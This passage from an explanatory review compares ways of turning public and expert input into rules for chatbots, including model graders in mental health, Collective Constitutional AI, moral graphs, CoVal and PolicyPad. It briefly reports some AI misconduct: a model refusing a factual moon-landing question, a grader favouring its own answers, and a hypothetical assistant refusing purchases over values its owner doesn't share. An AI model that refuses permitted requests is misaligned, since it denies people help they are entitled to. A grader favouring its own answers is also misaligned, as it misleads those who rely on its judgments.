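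Bentley and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adding GPT-4o, the pilot's grader, to the panel of clinicians as one more rater. Agreement barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.76, so the model agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would. More worryingly, the four models they tested caught only 77% to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as potentially very harmful. The conversations were simulated, and the researchers work at Spring Health, which publishes the test. A smaller project on psychosis, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), also found promising results for a single model grading by clinicians' criteria, which did slightly better than a panel of models.

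Models seem less reliable when the standard is broad. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, asked four models and three experts with psychiatric training to rate responses to 1,000 conversations. The models ranked chatbots much as the experts did on how much guidance they gave, but overrated their empathy by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The models' safety rankings were unreliable, perhaps partly because the experts' scores differed little, with every chatbot averaging between 4.4 and 5.

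In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models pairs of answers that 149 physicians had compared, and asked them to choose the more accurate or more useful answer without detailed criteria for each question. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which of four AI systems was best but ordered the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and its own product ranked first.

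These studies differ in too many ways to prove that specific criteria make model graders reliable, though the pattern supports the pilot's use of concrete rules. Feng and colleagues are more sceptical of fixed criteria. They argue that whoever writes them has to decide in advance what makes an answer good, and they cite evidence that direct comparisons are more accurate in fields that need a lot of expertise. A grader that follows fixed criteria also can't give credit for a good idea that the criteria leave out.

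### One rule, several readings

Even a capable grader has to interpret the rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turned Anthropic's published principles into 56 rules and asked five models whether responses in real conversations followed them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85% of conversations.

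Such rules are much vaguer than the pilot's, but models also disagree about how to apply detailed documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The requests forced a choice between competing values, and any two of the models agreed only about 70% of the time. In one case, a chatbot used a made-up example to explain how banks assess loans. One model approved the response because it was clearly educational, while another objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Most disagreements came from different readings of the document rather than carelessness.

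Some of the pilot's rules leave similar room for interpretation. One requires enough detail for the user to act on a recommendation immediately "if indicated", and a grader has to decide when that is. Another tells the chatbot to "try to" include vetted sources, so it's unclear whether a response without any breaks the rule. The test on 65 responses might not reveal such problems, because it checked only the overall score, and a harsh reading of one rule can cancel out a lenient reading of another. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rigorously check the rules for vagueness and that GPT-4o may not apply them as an expert would. They suggest training a grader specifically for this task and testing it.

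Rewording a rule can reduce disagreement about how to apply it. He and colleagues used a model to revise five troublesome rules and measured disagreement among 12 ways of reading each one, where 0 meant that all the readings gave the same verdict. For a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty, disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027 when the wording became "must not promote or condone". Most of the people who compared the two versions saw no major change in meaning. But the new version no longer requires the chatbot to speak out against cruelty, and almost any ordinary response satisfies it. Because a rule can become easier to apply by requiring less, the experts would need to rate a reworded rule against the objectives again.

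Clear wording doesn't guarantee a good rule either. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench case in which one criterion awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and another deducted 10 points for it, apparently because several physicians had written the criteria without reconciling their views. In another case, about chest pain, a translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses to the Japanese version met it. When the researchers changed the criterion to require 119, Japan's emergency number, 48 of the same responses met it.

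## Other methods: public principles, public judgments and expert drafting

Chain of Alignment has experts turn public aims into rules. A developer could instead have the public write the principles, infer what people want from their judgments of actual answers, or have experts draft the rules without a public vote. Researchers have tried all three methods, and in one case they trained a model on the result, which nobody has done with Chain of Alignment's reward.

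### Principles from the public

That model came from an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't fulfil, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

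To choose among them, the researchers multiplied the levels of agreement in two opinion groups:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

An algorithm put people with similar votes into two groups. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, the statement scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. Chain of Alignment uses demographic groups, which can hide a like-minded minority spread across all of them. Polis can find such a minority if it is large enough to form its own group. With only two groups among 1,000 people, however, Polis would still miss a small minority.

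The main attraction of this method is that few steps separate the participants' words from the training. The researchers selected the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's version. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

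Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The two did about equally well on maths and general knowledge, and raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, but the gap was barely significant and implies they would choose it only about 53% of the time. The public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, whatever their politics, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more willing to answer factual questions on touchy subjects. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused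 to answer.

Because only the constitutions differed, the public's version probably caused the reduction in bias. The reduction doesn't show that the model follows the constitution's other principles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether it does. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

Konya and colleagues object that applying a principle such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" requires value judgments, which gives the model some of the public's power. Their own rules leave less to the model's judgment. They could check their scores against experts' ratings, but not against the behaviour of a trained model.

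*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) also describes such principles as too vague, giving "The AI should be fun" as an example. Its alternative, moral graph elicitation, asks about values in a specific situation, such as a Christian girl asking a chatbot for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters in answering her and summarises their answers. One participant might want to help her find people with more life experience, and another to encourage her to make her own choice. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in that situation, and their judgments form the moral graph.

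In a trial with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly even though nobody had designated those people as experts. This could work well for questions where experience matters more than training, but it is less clear that ordinary participants would recognise the best advice about stopping a medication, for example. The graph also records which value should take priority, while the Chain of Alignment pilot left its rankings out of the reward. Klingefjord and his co-authors left training a model to future work.

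### Judgments of actual answers

Many people would struggle to write a principle for a chatbot but can easily say which of two answers they prefer. Their choice can also show how they handle a conflict between aims. For example, when one reply to a self-diagnosed user is more comforting and the other is more accurate, the person choosing has to weigh comfort against accuracy. People who voted on the pilot's objectives never had to make that tradeoff.

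OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of this kind with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

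The 80% figure depends on how one model interpreted a document that leaves room for interpretation. OpenAI also notes that the model's earlier training included human preference data, which probably affected its rankings. Its agreement with participants may therefore be partly unrelated to the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested revisions and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher recognised that participants would want a chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the automated approach did not.

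OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They had to consider risks that participants couldn't see from a single conversation, such as a permissive rule making mass political manipulation easier. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Chain of Alignment did better here because the public voted on the objectives after experts had revised them. OpenAI also said it was less likely to accept changes to instructions with more authority. Those with the most authority include the hard safety rules that users and developers can't override, so the public had the least influence over the rules for which mistakes could be most dangerous.

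Rankings alone don't explain why people prefer an answer, so OpenAI had also asked the same participants to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and to add their own if they wished. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the results as a dataset with 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. One version, CoVal-full, keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the answer should give arguments on both sides, and another is that it should take a clear, one-sided position. The other version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other, which for this question include giving arguments on both sides.

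CoVal-full scores an answer by adding up points for each criterion it meets. A criterion's points are its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 8 on average adds 8 × 2 = 16 points, while one that a single person wrote and rated at 8 adds 8. The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, some of whom hadn't taken part before. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores did better at predicting the group's combined ranking, matching about 75% of its pairwise orderings. Guessing would get 50% on either measure. Individual choices are harder to predict partly because people disagree, and many of the answers were close in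 quality. For both reasons, these figures aren't directly comparable with the pilot's much higher agreement with experts.

CoVal-full records what the losing side wanted, which Chain of Alignment discards. A developer could use this record to see whom a default would disappoint, or to offer more than one default. But the developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should do, and any single score depends on how they combine the ratings.

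The criteria also mix aims with predictions, as Konya and his co-authors would expect. In an example about a parent who wants to discuss homosexuality with a child, one criterion is that the chatbot should provide a short scripted dialogue. Anyone who supports this presumably predicts that a script will help. The prediction is at least visible, so an expert could challenge it.

### Rules drafted by experts

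The case for leaving drafting to professionals is that they know things the public wouldn't think to ask for. Between January and April 2024, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers held 19 online workshops in which nine mental health experts sorted example queries and wrote rules for answering them. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) describe the workshops and a tool they built in response in *PolicyPad*. Three of the paper's six authors also co-wrote Chain of Alignment.

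The experts enjoyed working together and resolved many disagreements quickly. But they had no model that followed their rules, so they couldn't see how the rules worked in practice. One of them warned that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". In *Policy Prototyping for LLMs*, Feng, Cheong and colleagues (2024) see the same weakness in public-input methods such as Collective Constitutional AI, where participants contribute early and may not learn what effect they had until the developer releases the model. The Chain of Alignment pilot shares this weakness, since its experts also had no chatbot that followed their rules.

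PolicyPad lets a small group edit rules in a shared document while each member tests a chatbot that follows the current draft. If the group rewrites one of the chatbot's answers, the tool suggests a rule that would produce a similar answer. Feng and colleagues evaluated it with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, who worked in groups of two to four. Each group also used a simpler version that had a chatbot but no tools for sharing and discussing example conversations.

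With PolicyPad, the groups wrote 40 rules that the researchers considered new compared with published documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, versus ten with the simpler version. But when experts rated another group's work, they didn't rate the PolicyPad rules significantly higher than the others. Still, a layperson might well miss some of the additions. One group wanted the chatbot to refer users to a therapist once a conversation reached treatments such as exposure therapy. Another wanted it to provide crisis contacts without much surrounding text, because a distressed person may not read a long answer.

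Some of the experts' disagreements were about values. The mental health groups differed over whether a chatbot should act like a therapist. Therapists also have a personal stake in this question, because a chatbot that does their job well could replace them. Several groups wrote rules to stop a chatbot from imitating them, and Feng and colleagues count experts' ability to do this as a benefit. Such rules may protect users from bad therapy, but they could also deny wanted help to people who can't afford a therapist. This is a good reason to let the public choose the aims even if experts write every rule.

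Outsiders also have difficulty judging expert involvement in writing rules. Feng and colleagues observe that leading developers regularly have outside experts test models before release, but that there is little documentation of experts helping to write the policies.

### The methods compared

| Method | What the public is asked | Who turns it into rules | What happens to disagreement | What was tested | Who has the final say |
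|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Alignment | Which aims a chatbot should serve | Experts, with help from GPT-4 | Only widely shared aims survive | Whether scores match experts' ratings of 65 responses | The public on aims; experts and researchers on rules |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Which principles it should follow | Researchers, who lightly edit the public's statements | Principles need support in both opinion groups | A trained model's bias, abilities, helpfulness and harmlessness | Researchers, who set the cut-off |
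| Moral graph elicitation | Which values are wiser in a given situation | Nobody yet | Participants compare the competing values | Whether participants felt represented and found the result fair | Participants on the graph, which no model uses yet |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | Which answers are better, and why | OpenAI researchers and a reasoning model | The proposals focus on shared preferences | How often people agree with a model applying the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
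| CoVal | What a good answer should do or avoid | Participants, who add to and rate ready-made criteria | The full version keeps it; the core version removes it | Whether scores predict people's rankings of new answers | Nobody; it is a research dataset |
| PolicyPad | Nothing | Small groups of experts | The group discusses it | Whether the tool leads to more new rules | The developer, if it uses the rules |

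### Better results or fairness?

OpenAI kept the final say, and whether that matters depends on why the public should be involved. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines two reasons. Public input might lead to better decisions, or it might be wrong to impose values on people who had no say, however good the results.

One argument that public input leads to better decisions is that people know what is good for them. Another is Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and a larger electorate is right even more often. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Chain of Alignment's concern about Alice is that, on medical questions, members of the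 public may be more likely to be wrong than right.

The theorem also assumes there is a right answer, which is doubtful for questions about values. Experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. The argument that people know their own interests fits Chain of Alignment better, because it supports asking people about their aims without assuming they can predict what will achieve those aims. Steingrüber and Baum add that people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests, so even this argument needs evidence.

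The fairness argument starts from the idea that a developer can restrict people through a model's behaviour. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an assistant that refuses to buy meat because of values its owner doesn't share. They argue that this counts as coercion only if the owner can't easily use another assistant or go to the shop. If several chatbots with different values are available, the fairness argument is much weaker. But someone in a crisis is unlikely to compare chatbots, so the argument is probably stronger for high-risk mental health conversations than for most uses of a chatbot.

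The principles everyone accepts may also be too general to guide a model. Someone then has to add detail, which may introduce values that people never accepted. Chain of Alignment runs this risk when its experts turn broad objectives into rules.

A company that seeks public input to make better decisions can treat it as advice and reject what it considers mistaken, as OpenAI did. But if the purpose is fairness, a company that can discard the result hasn't given people much of a say. None of the methods in the table requires a developer to adopt its results.

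Fairness may also require giving the public a say in other decisions. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want collective input throughout development, beginning with whether to build a system for a particular use. Participants in the Chain of Alignment pilot said what a chatbot should achieve in a mental health crisis, but they might reasonably have wanted to decide first whether it should handle such conversations.

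Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough on their own, and that a combination may be best in at least some settings. They leave open which questions should go to experts and which to the public. Chain of Alignment is one way to combine the two.

### Rules or judgment?

Methods for producing precise rules would matter less if models no longer needed such rules. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Anthropic had moved in a similar direction in January, with a constitution that relies more on explaining its principles.

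The change to OpenAI's Model Spec seems modest. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance but kept firm safety boundaries and an order of priority for conflicting instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

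Capable models make some rules unnecessary. For example, OpenAI said in March 2026 that it used to advise models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this through training. A rule about acknowledging distress might become unnecessary in the same way. Rigid rules can also do harm in unforeseen cases, and a model that understands a rule's purpose is more likely to notice when this happens.

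But OpenAI also argued that intelligence can't settle trade-offs between values. If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate. Models also rarely know a user's full situation. Even a very capable chatbot may have little information when it reads one short message from a stranger, so a rule based on clinical experience could help.

Chain of Alignment could adapt to either approach because its objectives don't depend on its rules. If a grader model judged answers directly against the objectives, the public would still choose those objectives. But the model would have to decide what counts as compassion, for example, so the objection that Konya and colleagues make to constitutional AI would apply here too. A developer could limit this problem by keeping expert rules for high-risk conversations, where a misjudgment could lead to someone's death,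 and relying more on the model's judgment for informational ones.
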